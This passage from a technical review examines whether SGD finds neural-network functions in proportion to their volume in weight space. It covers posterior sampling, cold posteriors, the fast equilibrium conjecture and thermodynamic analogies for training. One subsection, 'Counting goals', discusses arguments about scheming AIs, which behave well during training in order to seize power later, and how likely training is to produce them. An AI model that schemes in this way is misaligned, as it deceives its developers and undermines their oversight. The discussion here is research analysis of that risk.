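The number of possible functions helps explain this. On 100 test images, 100 functions make one error and 4,950 make two. For one-error networks to be more common, each one-error function must on average be more than 49.5 times as probable as each two-error function. Clean labels produce differences that large. Randomising labels flattens the distribution, so the greater number of worse functions begins to outweigh the larger volume of each better one. The optimiser's biases can also affect the outcome more.

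The agreement on clean data also doesn't show that training reached equilibrium, because a run that stops as soon as it fits the data has no time to explore the other weights that fit. Mingard and colleagues suggest instead that a function with an enormous volume usually also has an enormous basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to it. They compare this with the evolution of RNA, where the shapes that random sequences most often produce are also the ones that evolution tends to find first. If they are right, volume can predict the outcome of a search that never equilibrates, as long as the differences in volume are large enough to outweigh the details of the search.

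### Guessing the weights

For very small training sets, one can sample from the posterior directly. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) drew weights uniformly at random until a network classified every training example correctly. With few examples, this guess-and-check method had test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They concluded that good generalisation does not need the bias of gradient descent.

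Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this match to the way Chiang and colleagues had initialised SGD. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell 0 from 7 using 16 images. When they drew every initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier work, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and guessing reached 82.8%. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny when the network first fits the data, and SGD almost stops moving. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing did not improve, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU layer leaves the classification unchanged.

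They also started SGD from networks that guessing had found. These networks already classified the training images perfectly, but further training almost always improved their test accuracy. SGD was therefore moving towards functions that occupy a small part of the fitting volume and whose boundary between the classes lies further from the training images. Widening the networks helped SGD but made little difference to guessing.

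These results need not contradict Mingard's. A great many functions fit 16 images, but 10,000 images rule out most of the poor ones, and Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and the posterior agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Stopping early may also explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because they saw similar agreement when they used the optimiser Adagrad and trained for 64 more epochs after reaching perfect training accuracy.

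Theorists have since found cases where guessing fails and cases where it works. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues studied matrix factorisation in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025). In this problem, a network multiplies several matrices together to reconstruct an unknown one from partial measurements. The unknown matrix has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate all of it. They proved that guessing gets worse as the layers widen, until it does no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. With linear layers, this happens because the entries in a product of very wide random matrices behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so measuring some combinations of them gives no information about the rest. Earlier theorems show that gradient descent does well on the same problem. For linear networks with normalised weights, however, greater depth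 makes guessing better and eventually perfect, because long products of random matrices are close to low rank. Peleg and Hein had found that depth made guessing worse in their image classifiers, though with very few examples.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for ReLU networks. They considered a network of width W and depth D with weights drawn uniformly, within fixed limits, from all those that fit n examples. If a much smaller network of width w and depth d also explains the data, the probability of a wrong prediction is at most of order

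$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and the dimensions of the input and output. The proof embeds the small network in the large one in a huge number of ways. Each embedding leaves many of the large network's weights nearly free, and together they occupy far more volume than the networks that fit the data but generalise badly. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product is 300,000, although the large network has about 9 million weights. A version of the theorem also covers training sets in which an adversary has corrupted some labels.

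The bound grows in proportion to W, so for a fixed amount of data it becomes useless in a wide enough network. It is therefore compatible with Alexander and colleagues' theorem. Together, the two results suggest that volume favours good functions when the architecture can express a simple explanation in very many ways, and that width alone does not guarantee this.

### Measuring entropy by simulation

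Guessing weights at random becomes impractical beyond a few dozen examples, but physicists can measure volumes too small to hit by chance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, treated each weight as the coordinate of an atom and the training loss as the potential energy, then estimated the entropy for each combination of training loss and test performance.

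They used Wang–Landau sampling, which simulates a walk through weight space and keeps a running penalty for each such combination. Each visit to a combination raises its penalty, which pushes the walk towards combinations it has visited less. Once the walk visits all of them equally often, the penalties give the entropies up to a constant. To keep the volumes finite, the researchers limited each weight to ±2/√W, where W is the width of the network.

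Yang and colleagues then compared the highest-entropy networks with SGD's at the same training loss. In one test, a convolutional network with 362 weights learned to recognise digits from 250 images. At a training loss of about 0.04, the highest-entropy networks had a test accuracy of around 76%, compared with 68% for SGD's. High-entropy networks also did better on house prices, on points arranged in two spirals and on a small set of CIFAR-10 photographs. The two performed similarly on a chemical language task, for which the researchers trained only the last part of a pretrained model.

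To check the digit result, they ran an ordinary molecular-dynamics simulation at low temperature. Its test accuracy rose slowly towards 76%, and the rise continued even among moments when the training loss was between 0.040 and 0.041. A network can therefore reach its final loss long before the volume of weight space determines how well it generalises. This is evidence that SGD stops short of equilibrium in these small networks, and that they would have generalised better if it had reached equilibrium.

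The advantage shrank as networks widened. On a regression task with spirals, it was clear at a width of 30 and had disappeared at 1,000, where the network had just over a million weights. The comparison there used Adam because SGD did much worse. The agreement at large width is consistent with Mingard's experiments, which used layers of 1,024 units.

Yang and colleagues found that typical networks that fit the training data performed better than networks trained with SGD, whereas Peleg and Hein found that they performed worse. A likely reason is that the two studies defined fitting differently. Peleg and Hein accepted any network that labelled the training images correctly, even by a narrow margin. Yang and colleagues required a low training loss from weights of limited size, which forces the network to separate the classes by a wider margin. So "the volume of networks that fit the data"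 has no definite meaning until one specifies the loss, the temperature and the distribution of random weights.

### Cold posteriors

Temperature is at the centre of a dispute about larger networks. Bayesian statisticians use a Gibbs distribution of their own,

$$p(\theta\mid S)\propto e^{-U(\theta)/T}, \qquad U(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)-\ln p(\theta)$$

The sum is the total cross-entropy loss, and the last term is equivalent to weight decay when the prior p(θ) is Gaussian. Bayes' rule requires T = 1. If the prior and the model were right, averaging predictions over this distribution would give the best expected results.

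In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled from the posterior of a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and of a text network on IMDb reviews. At temperature T = 1, both predicted worse than networks trained by SGD. For the image network, accuracy improved below T = 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the averaged predictions beat a single network trained by SGD. The text network did best between about T = 0.01 and T = 0.2. Setting T = 0.01 is equivalent to counting every example a hundred times and sharpening the prior to match, which Bayesian theory does not permit.

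The researchers looked for errors in their sampling and found none large enough to explain this cold-posterior effect, which persisted at every batch size they tried. They had more reason to suspect the prior, because a network drawn from it tended to assign nearly all images to the same few classes. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, and they did not identify its cause.

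Izmailov and colleagues (*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, 2021) used full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that needs much more computation. It moves the weights with momentum and corrects its errors by rejecting some moves. At T = 1, their text network beat both SGD and an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. They identified data augmentation as the main cause of cold posteriors, and the effect disappeared when they switched augmentation off. Augmentation adds flipped or shifted copies of the training images, which makes it unclear how many examples the sum in U should count. But augmentation cannot explain all of Wenzel and colleagues' results, since Wenzel's text network used none.

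According to *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), augmentation, curation and the prior can each produce the effect alone. Curation means leaving ambiguous examples out of a dataset, which makes the remaining labels more reliable than the model assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect and that researchers have struggled to identify the conditions under which the effect appears.

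Cold posteriors do not directly refute the claim that SGD samples functions by volume. Mingard and colleagues kept only functions that fit the data perfectly and did not narrow the prior. Wenzel and colleagues sharpened the prior along with the loss, so as T approaches zero their distribution shrinks to the most probable weight settings and volume no longer matters. They also measured the accuracy of averaged predictions, which could differ from that of an SGD-trained network for reasons unrelated to which functions SGD finds. But their results do rule out predicting a trained network's performance directly from the posterior at T = 1.

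### Counting goals

Some arguments about AI risk depend on the same question of what to count. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith asks whether training could produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training to gain power later. Many long-term goals would give an AI a reason to do this, and comparatively few goals match what its developers intended. On a strict counting argument, training will therefore probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which the number of such goals is a reason to take the possibility seriously unless something in training works against it.

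Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, makes a related argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) for the case where the path of training matters little. If training favours simple networks and many goals lead to deception, at least one of those goals is likely to be very simple.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that similar reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Of the functions that fit a training set, vastly more fail on new examples than succeed, yet trained networks usually succeed. On this view, the relevant quantity is the volume of weight space that produces each goal or function, rather than the number of goals or functions one can describe.

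The MNIST experiments support Belrose and Pope on that point. More than half of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions make between 47 and 53 errors on the 100 test images. Weighting all the functions equally therefore predicts an error rate near 50%, but SGD's error rate was below 2%.

The number of goals still matters when functions are weighted by volume. The probability of getting a schemer is the total volume of all the networks that scheme, which equals their number of distinct functions multiplied by the average volume of each. In Mingard's experiments, the better functions predominated with clean labels because each had so much more volume, but they did so less once some labels were random because the other functions were more numerous. Which of these cases resembles the choice between intended and scheming goals is an empirical question that the classifier experiments do not address. Their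 test images came from the same source as the training images, and a schemer and an honest AI would give the same answers on examples of that kind. The two would differ only in situations that training never included.

SGD also might not find functions in proportion to their volumes, even if somebody measured those volumes. Peleg and Hein's networks moved away from the typical fitting function towards rarer ones, which happened to be better. In Mingard's closest match, the probability that SGD found a function could still differ severalfold from the probability based on its volume. If the total volumes of intended and scheming networks were within a factor of ten of each other, that agreement would be too loose to predict which kind training would find.

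## Normalised image classifiers whose outputs settle while their weights keep moving

Many of the classifiers in the previous section stopped training as soon as they fitted their data, too early to show whether the influence of the starting point would eventually disappear. Other researchers have trained image classifiers for hundreds or thousands of epochs to find out. Their results suggest that the distribution of a network's outputs can settle within a practical training run, while its weights keep drifting even in the longest runs observed. The evidence comes from networks with normalisation layers, whose training is unusually easy to analyse.

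### Scale invariance and the length of the weight vector

Batch normalisation, a common kind in image classifiers, takes the input to each unit, subtracts its average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. If all the weights that feed a unit double, its input doubles and so does the standard deviation, so the division cancels the change. A loss with this property is scale-invariant:

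$$L(c\,\theta) = L(\theta)\quad\text{for every } c>0$$

Only the direction of θ affects what the network computes. The last layer usually has no normalisation after it, so experimenters who want exact scale invariance freeze that layer at its initial values.

Scaling θ up or down doesn't change the network's output, so the gradient of the loss is always at right angles to θ. The gradient's size grows in proportion to 1/|θ| as the weights shrink, because a step of a given length turns a shorter vector through a larger angle.

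By Pythagoras' theorem, a step at right angles to θ always makes it longer. Weight decay makes it shorter. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, approximated SGD by a continuous process and derived an equation for the balance between these effects. Let G be |θ|², and let N be the total variance of the gradient noise when the weight vector has length 1. With time t measured in steps,

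$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -2\eta\lambda G + \frac{\eta^2 N}{G}$$

The noise term dominates when the weights are short and the decay term when they are long, so G settles where the two are equal, at √(ηN/2λ). The angle through which a step turns the weights depends on the effective learning rate η/G, which at this balance is

$$\frac{\eta}{G} = \sqrt{\frac{2\eta\lambda}{N}}$$

The learning rate and the weight decay now appear only as a product, ηλ, which Li and his co-authors call the intrinsic learning rate. Halving the learning rate and doubling the weight decay leaves it unchanged. In these networks, weight decay mainly controls the speed of training, because shrinking all the weights together cannot simplify the function.

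The same conclusion follows without the continuous approximation. SGD with weight decay makes the update

$$\theta_{k+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L_B(\theta_k)$$

Substituting θ = √η φ, and using the fact that the gradient at √η φ is 1/√η times the gradient at φ, gives

$$\varphi_{k+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\varphi_k - \nabla L_B(\varphi_k)$$

Two runs with the same ηλ and the same batches therefore have weights that differ only by a constant factor throughout training, as long as their initial weights differ by that same factor. If training eventually stops depending on the initial scale, η and λ affect the function only through their product.

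Scale invariance also means that no setting of the weights minimises the sum of the loss and the weight-decay penalty, because shrinking the weights always reduces the penalty without changing the loss. When the loss is almost zero, the gradient is tiny and weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, until an ordinary step changes their direction so much that the loss jumps. Li and colleagues saw this in a 32-layer residual network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all the images at every step to eliminate gradient noise. The network easily reached 100% training accuracy but never stayed there for long.

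### Evidence that the weights do not mix

Weight averaging gives one reason to think that training does not mix in weight space. When Li and colleagues averaged a network's weights from two epochs of the same run, test accuracy rose by about 2%. Such averaging works when both sets of weights lie in the same bowl-shaped region of the loss. Earlier studies had found no such improvement from averaging networks with different initialisations. If a run had mixed, two snapshots taken far apart would be no more alike than snapshots from separate runs, and averaging them would not help, but averaging within a run still helped at about ten times the normal length of training.

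The distance between snapshots of the weights kept growing as the time between them increased, until it was about as large as the length of the weight vector, which averaged 39 between epochs 2,000 and 8,000. For two vectors of equal length, a distance that large means an angle of roughly 60 degrees. If the run had reached a local equilibrium and was fluctuating around the bottom of one bowl, the distance would have levelled off. So the weights had neither spread over the whole space nor settled into a steady distribution within one region.

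Without weight decay, the weights of a scale-invariant network cannot mix even in principle, because their norm only grows and they therefore have no stationary distribution.

### The fast equilibrium conjecture

Although the weights kept moving, training and test errors levelled off soon after the length of the weight vector did, and further training at the same settings did not change any statistic that Li and colleagues measured. They proposed the fast equilibrium conjecture to describe this.

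Take two groups of runs with different histories and give them the same learning rate and weight decay from now on. Let F(θ; x) be the network's output for an input x. According to the conjecture, there is a time T of order 1/(ηλ) after which

$$d_{TV}\big(P[F(\theta_t;x)],\,P[F(\theta'_t;x)]\big)\approx 0$$

for every x in some range of inputs. Here θ and θ′ are weights from the two groups, and d_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A distance of zero means that nobody could tell from the outputs for x which history a run had.

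The known general bound on mixing time in weight space is exp(C/η), where η is the learning rate and C depends on the loss. Cutting the learning rate tenfold makes the conjectured time ten times longer, but it raises the general bound to the tenth power. Li and his co-authors exclude some pathological starting points, such as a network in which every unit is permanently inactive.

They also proposed a stronger version, in which the two groups stay indistinguishable even if training then continues under a new schedule. This is much harder to satisfy, because two networks can give the same outputs at one point and still respond differently to further training.

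### Five hundred runs on digits

Testing whether whole distributions of outputs agree requires many runs, so Li and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST 500 times under each of three schedules. The first kept both the learning rate and the weight decay at 0.1. The second started with four times that learning rate and halved it every 40 epochs, and the third did the same with the weight decay. From epoch 81, all three had the same intrinsic learning rate.

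Their average training and test errors then became almost identical. At epoch 121 the researchers cut the learning rate to 0.01 and turned off weight decay. The errors then fell along the same curve for every schedule, as the strong version predicts.

For each test image, they also compared how often the 500 runs of each schedule chose each digit. Even finite samples from the same distribution differ, but the mismatch should shrink as the samples grow, and it did. The result was the same when all the runs in one group started from the same initial weights, so in that group the random choice of batches alone was enough to produce the full spread of outcomes.

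Agreement on predicted digits is easier to achieve than agreement on everything a network does. Most runs classify most MNIST images correctly, so even unrelated groups would agree on them. The researchers allowed for this by comparing the mismatch between the two groups' predictions with the sum of their error rates, which is the mismatch there would be if the groups made their mistakes on entirely different images. The experiment tested only ordinary digits and no unusual inputs.

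It also provides little evidence about speed. With η and λ both at 0.1, 1/(ηλ) is only 100 steps, so 40 epochs was ample time.

### Five schedules on photographs

The CIFAR-10 experiment used more typical settings. Li and colleagues trained the 32-layer residual network under five schedules that differed for the first 500 epochs. One held the learning rate at 0.4, another started at 32 times that value and halved the rate every 100 epochs, and the others moved the learning rate up and down. One of these last three moved the weight decay as well. At epoch 500 all five had a learning rate of 0.4 and a weight decay of 0.0005.

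After that, their accuracies, weight lengths and effective learning rates became similar. At epoch 1,000 the researchers divided the learning rate by ten and removed weight decay, and every run reached the same best test accuracy of about 95%. They found similar agreement with another architecture, VGG16 (about 94%), and with the residual network on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset (about 78%).

Equal accuracy is weaker evidence than the digit-by-digit comparison on MNIST, because two networks can both score 95% and make different mistakes. Here 1/(ηλ) is 5,000 steps, or about 13 epochs at a batch size of 128, so the runs had nearly 40 times that long to become alike.

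To measure how quickly networks equilibrate, the researchers trained VGG16 networks with several intrinsic learning rates ηλ to equilibrium, then divided the learning rate by ten and multiplied the weight decay by ten. This kept ηλ the same but reduced the effective learning rate to a tenth of its equilibrium value. The number of steps each network took to recover was almost proportional to 1/(ηλ). But the intervention did not change the weights, so each network started from a state that already belonged to the right equilibrium. A network could recover from this mild disturbance faster than it would lose the effects of a completely different training history.

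Even if the conjecture is true, it does not specify the common distribution. Researchers can use one schedule's results to predict another's, but only after training at least one group of networks. The agreement is also between groups of runs, so it cannot be used to predict what the next network will do unless the distribution is concentrated.

### Why the network people keep is not at equilibrium

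A learning rate η of 0.1 and a weight decay λ of 0.0005 are common choices for these networks, and they make 1/(ηλ) 20,000 steps. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch takes 391 steps at a batch size of 128, and 20,000 steps is about 51 epochs. Cutting the learning rate tenfold raises 1/(ηλ) to 200,000 steps, or about 512 epochs.

Practitioners usually make one or more such cuts and stop soon after the last one. The norm equation shows what happens in that time. When N is constant, its solution is

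$$\left(\frac{G}{\eta}\right)^2 = \frac{N}{2\eta\lambda} + \left[\left(\frac{G_0}{\eta}\right)^2-\frac{N}{2\eta\lambda}\right]e^{-4\eta\lambda t}$$

where G₀ is the value of G at the cut. The cut immediately reduces the effective learning rate η/G by a factor of ten, because the weights have not yet had time to change length. But at equilibrium η/G is proportional to √(ηλ), so it should fall only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The effective learning rate therefore has to climb back up as the weights get shorter. For the settings above, it begins at 32% of its new equilibrium value and has reached only 36% after 40 epochs.

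The slow climb in the effective learning rate explains why accuracy often improves sharply after a learning-rate cut and then gradually worsens. The cut reduces the noise, so the network can descend into a nearby low-loss region, but the noise then grows with the effective learning rate. Stopping early gives a network that is near its best accuracy but still far from the equilibrium of its final settings.

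These times are for plain SGD, but many recipes add momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. By a rule of thumb that Li and colleagues mention, momentum of 0.9 acts like a tenfold increase in the learning rate, which shortens the first two times to about 5 and 51 epochs. A standard recipe also cuts the learning rate a second time, which brings the time back to 512 epochs for the final phase. If the cuts come at epochs 80 and 120, the first phase is much longer than 1/(ηλ), the second is slightly shorter, and the last normally ends long before the network can equilibrate.

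Li and colleagues concluded that the final network should depend only on the last equilibrium that training reached and the short descent that followed. Similarly, the structure of glass depends largely on the temperature at which the cooling liquid last had time to equilibrate. A high initial learning rate, which many practitioners consider essential for good generalisation, should therefore only save time. In their experiments, a network that started with a learning rate of 0.001 did as well as one on the standard schedule, but its learning rate was not cut until epoch 5,000.

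Networks that had equilibrated at a smaller intrinsic learning rate achieved higher test accuracy after the last learning-rate cut. Predicting the finished network therefore requires the intrinsic learning rate of the last equilibrium and the schedule after it, as well as the loss, data and architecture.

### Progress that the accuracy does not reveal

The figures of 51 and 512 epochs are rough estimates, and the true times may be many times longer. In *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay*, Li, Wang and Yu (2022) trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.8 and a weight decay of 0.0005. With these settings, 1/(ηλ) is only 6.4 epochs. Training accuracy, test accuracy and weight length all levelled off within 100 epochs.

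The researchers then took the network at various epochs, cut the learning rate to 0.001 and trained it for 1,000 more epochs. The networks taken from later in the run reached significantly higher test accuracy than the one from epoch 100. Something was therefore still changing at epoch 100, about 16 times 1/(ηλ) into the run, that the standard measurements had not picked up.

As in the Toda chain, some quantities settle before others. A network's current accuracy can stop depending on how long it has trained, while its accuracy after a further cut still depends on training time. Only the accuracy after the cut, which settles later, would be useful for deciding when to make it.

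### Three proofs and their assumptions

Mathematicians have proved versions of the conjecture under different assumptions about the loss. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Three-stage Evolution and Fast Equilibrium for SGD with Non-degerate Critical Points*, assumed that the minima are isolated points and the noise is standard Gaussian, and found that training then goes through three stages. Li, Wang and Yu summarise the durations as follows, omitting constants, where C depends on the loss.

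| Stage | What happens | Order of the time needed | With ηλ = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | The weights move down towards a minimum | 1/√(ηλ) | 141 steps |
| Diffusion | The weights spread out around that minimum | 1/(ηλ) | 20,000 steps |
| Tunnelling | The weights cross barriers to other minima | exp(C/(ηλ)) | about 7 × 10⁸⁶ steps if C is 0.01 |

The diffusion stage ends in a temporary equilibrium, which is a metastable state in the terms of the first section. A real run could reach this state, but reaching the true equilibrium would require waiting for tunnelling. This explains the gap between the conjectured time and the exponential bound. Wang and Wang acknowledge that their assumptions do not represent typical training, but they report experiments in which the mechanism seems to hold more generally.

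Li, Wang and Yu object that the minima of real networks are not isolated. Networks with more weights than they need have connected sets of minima, along which the weights can move without raising the loss. If the minima were isolated, diffusion would only spread the weights around one solution, and could not explain why accuracy after a cut keeps improving.

They therefore assumed that the minima form a single smooth, connected surface, and that the noise pushes the weights in every direction along it. Training first descends to the surface and then diffuses over it. They proved that, as ηλ tends to zero with η at most a fixed multiple of λ, the direction of the weights reaches a given stage of this diffusion after

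$$\frac{1}{4\eta\lambda}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{2\lambda}{\eta}\left(e^{2\tau}-1\right)\right)$$

steps, where τ measures how far the diffusion has progressed. As τ grows, the distribution approaches the same limit for every starting point near the surface. The theorem covers SGD itself as well as its continuous approximation.

For large τ, the number of steps is roughly τ/(2ηλ). The τ at which the diffusion mixes depends on the shape of the surface, and nobody knows it for a real network. If it were 50, reaching equilibrium would take about 25/(ηλ) steps. Li, Wang and Yu call their result a partial proof. Among other conditions, it requires a loss that is four times differentiable, which ReLU networks do not have. Their time formula fitted well when they tested it on a toy model with ten weights whose solutions form a circle.

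*Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives the most general result so far. It drops the assumptions that the minima are isolated, that the region around them forms a single basin, and that the set of minima is analytic (a strong form of smoothness). The main technical step is a proof that, with probability close to 1, a run stays in the basin where it started for an exponentially long time.

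That step makes fast equilibrium possible within a basin, but it also keeps runs from different basins apart. These runs can have the same distribution of outputs only if the basins contain the same functions in the same proportions. Some basins do, because they differ only by a swap of hidden units. The MNIST results are what we would expect if nearly all the basins that training reaches were equivalent in this way, but no theorem guarantees that they are.

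According to the diffusion theorem, the direction of the weights mixes, and the outputs mix as a consequence. In the experiments, however, the weights were still drifting long after the outputs seemed settled. A full explanation would have to show why so much of the weights' movement does not change the function.

### Fitting a temperature to SGD

Even if the outputs reach a steady distribution, thermodynamics may not describe it. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) tested whether SGD at a fixed learning rate minimises the free energy, which is the average loss minus temperature times entropy. They trained four-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps, at learning rates from 0.00001 to 1. After every step they rescaled the weights to length 1, which kept the effective learning rate constant and removed the need for weight decay.

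At each learning rate, they measured the average loss U and estimated the entropy S from the distances between 1,000 snapshots of one run. They then looked for a temperature T that made the free energy, U − TS, lower at that learning rate than at any other they had tried. Because they chose T this way rather than calculating it in advance, the free energy is lowest in the right place by construction. The test is whether such a T exists and whether it rises with the learning rate.

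There may be no temperature that makes the free energy lowest at a given learning rate. Suppose three increasing learning rates give entropies of 0, 1 and 2. If the losses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, any temperature between 0.1 and 0.3 makes the free energy lowest at the middle learning rate. If the losses are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, no temperature does. In general, every learning rate has a suitable temperature when loss rises with entropy at an ever steeper rate. This condition rules out some systems, but many could meet it without having a Gibbs distribution.

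A small network with 8 channels, which could not fit all the training images, passed the test. Its temperature rose steadily as the learning rate increased from 0.00018 to 0.01. The researchers left out lower rates, at which the run had not stabilised, and higher ones, at which the weights moved almost at random.

A network with 64 channels, which could fit all the images, behaved in the same way at learning rates between 0.001 and 0.0052, but at low learning rates its loss and entropy never stabilised. Its running temperature, the ratio of the change in loss to the change in entropy during training, fell steadily towards zero. The researchers found the same contrast with a residual network and on CIFAR-100.

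The gradient noise explains the difference. In the small network, reducing the loss on some images increases it on others, so individual gradients differ even where the average loss is lowest, and the noise never stops. If a network can fit every image, all the individual gradients vanish at the solution, and so does the noise. The 64-channel network only approximately matched this case. Its individual gradients shrank more slowly than their average, roughly in proportion to the average raised to the power 0.78, and the exponent approached 1 only with fewer training images.

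At zero temperature, nothing moves the weights from one perfect fit to another, so which fit training reaches depends on where it started. Ordinary weight decay might prevent this because, according to the norm equation, the weights would shrink as the noise faded, raising the effective learning rate until training became unstable again. The experiment excluded that effect by fixing the norm of the weights.

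The entropy estimate is also weak, because the snapshots come from a limited stretch of one run and measure only how widely the weights spread in that time. If the weights are still drifting, the estimate is lower than the entropy of any full equilibrium, and the two may vary differently with the learning rate.

### An ideal gas of weights

A companion study restored weight decay and took the analogy further. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics…*, treated weight decay as pressure p and half the squared length of the weights as volume V. For a network with d weights and noise variance σ² = N/(d − 1) in each direction, they defined

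$$T=\sqrt{\frac{\eta\lambda\sigma^2}{2(d-1)}},\qquad R=\frac{d-1}{2}$$

These quantities satisfy the ideal gas law, pV = RT. Substituting the definitions shows that this is the same equation as the balance between noise and weight decay, and the researchers describe their test of it as mainly a sanity check.

They had higher hopes for a prediction about entropy. Thermodynamics relates the way a gas's entropy changes with pressure to the way its volume changes with temperature. Translated into training, this Maxwell relation becomes

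$$\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial\ln\eta}\right)_{\lambda}-\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial\ln\lambda}\right)_{\eta}=\frac{d-1}{2}$$

They trained a thin version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at each of many combinations of η and λ. The network had 43,692 weights, so the right-hand side of the relation is about 21,846. They again estimated entropy from 1,000 snapshots and smoothed the noisy estimates with a quadratic fit. The two sides agreed to within about 3%.

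The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because any steady distribution, Gibbs or not, would satisfy the relation provided that the network no longer depended on the initial length of its weights. The left-hand side is the rate at which entropy changes when η rises and λ falls with their product fixed. As the substitution θ = √η φ showed, this only rescales the weights. If η becomes four times as large and λ a quarter as large, every weight doubles and the entropy rises by (d − 1) ln 2, as the relation requires.

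The same argument applies to the entropy estimate. With 1,000 points in 43,692 dimensions, the theoretical bound on the estimator's bias is hardly smaller than with a single point. The researchers assumed the bias was the same at every setting and took the 3% agreement as support. But doubling the weights also doubles the distances between snapshots, so an estimate based on those distances changes by the right amount even if it is badly biased.

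The theory assumes that the noise variance σ² is constant, but it varied with the settings, mainly with ηλ. The temperature therefore did not always rise with the learning rate. At a weight decay of 0.1, it fell as the learning rate went from 0.1 to about 0.32, then rose. The entropy relation still held because it compares settings with the same ηλ, where σ² hardly changes.

A simulation with only three weights and equal noise in all directions passed stronger tests. Its average loss and entropy matched the values for a Gibbs distribution, and its free energy was lowest at or very near the predicted settings. The researchers could not repeat those tests on ResNet-18 because its gradient noise differs between directions. In that case the quantity that acts as the energy is no longer the training loss, and they had no formula for that quantity.

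## Gradient noise that varies with position, and a steady state that is not equilibrium

In one dimension, it is easy to work out what replaces the training loss as the energy. Take a network with a single weight θ and let D(θ) be the strength of the noise, which acts as a temperature but varies from place to place. The current of probability is

$$J = -p\,L'(\theta) - \frac{d}{d\theta}\big(D(\theta)\,p\big)$$

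Setting it to zero gives

$$p(\theta)\propto\frac{1}{D(\theta)}\exp\left(-\int\frac{L'(\theta)}{D(\theta)}\,d\theta\right)$$

When D is constant, this is the Gibbs distribution. When D varies, the factor 1/D makes copies of the network collect where the noise is weak, even if the loss there is flat. The integral also divides the slope at each point by the noise there, so a climb in loss through a low-noise region reduces the probability density more than an equal climb through a noisy one.

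### Two minima with the same loss

Suppose that two minima, A and B, have the same loss and are separated by a barrier of height 1. The noise strength is 0.1 on A's side of the barrier and 0.2 on B's side. Climbing from A to the top adds 1/0.1 = 10 to the integral, and descending to B takes away only 1/0.2 = 5. Therefore

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \frac{0.2}{0.1}\,e^{10-5}\approx 297$$

The density at A, the quieter minimum, is about 300 times the density at B, although the two minima have the same loss. If the valleys have the same curvature, a copy is about 210 times as likely to be in A's valley as in B's. This ratio is lower because the stronger noise around B spreads copies over a wider region. Copies collect in A because they escape from B much more easily. The barrier multiplies the escape time by about e⁵, or 150, for a copy in B and by about e¹⁰, or 22,000, for a copy in A.

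In real networks the noise tends to be strongest in directions where the loss curves sharply. According to Huang and Deng, this alignment makes sharp minima easier to leave. SGD could therefore favour flat minima for a reason unrelated to their volume.

### Landauer's argument

In 1975 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that the noise along the route between two states can determine which of them is more probable. *Heat bounds and the blowtorch theorem* (Maes and Netočný, 2012) describes his example, a particle crossing an energy barrier with different temperatures on its two sides.

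Suppose the noise strength in the calculation above is instead 0.1 everywhere except on the upper half of B's slope, where it is 0.2. The climb from A still contributes 10, but the climb from B contributes 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. A is therefore favoured by e²·⁵, or about 12 to 1, even though the two minima have the same loss, curvature and noise. Moving the noisy stretch to the upper half of A's slope reverses the odds.

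No measurement close to the two minima could reveal this difference. The first section's comparison of valleys by depth and volume depended on the noise being uniform. When the noise varies with position, knowing the loss, flatness and gradient noise at two trained solutions is not enough to tell which one SGD would favour in the long run.

Maes and Netočný turned the argument into a theorem about systems that jump between a finite number of states. Each jump releases or absorbs heat, and each link between two states has an activation factor, which speeds up or slows down jumps in both directions equally. At equilibrium, the activation factors don't affect how often the system occupies each state. But if one route from state 1 to state 2 releases heat and another absorbs it, changing the activation factors alone can make either state the more probable one.

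A system jumps between three states, numbered clockwise around a ring, and every clockwise jump releases heat equal to twice the temperature. If the links are identical, the system spends a third of its time in each state. Nearly blocking the link between states 1 and 2 makes state 1 about 55 times as probable as state 2. Nearly blocking the link between states 3 and 1 instead makes state 2 about seven times as probable as state 1.

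### When probability circulates

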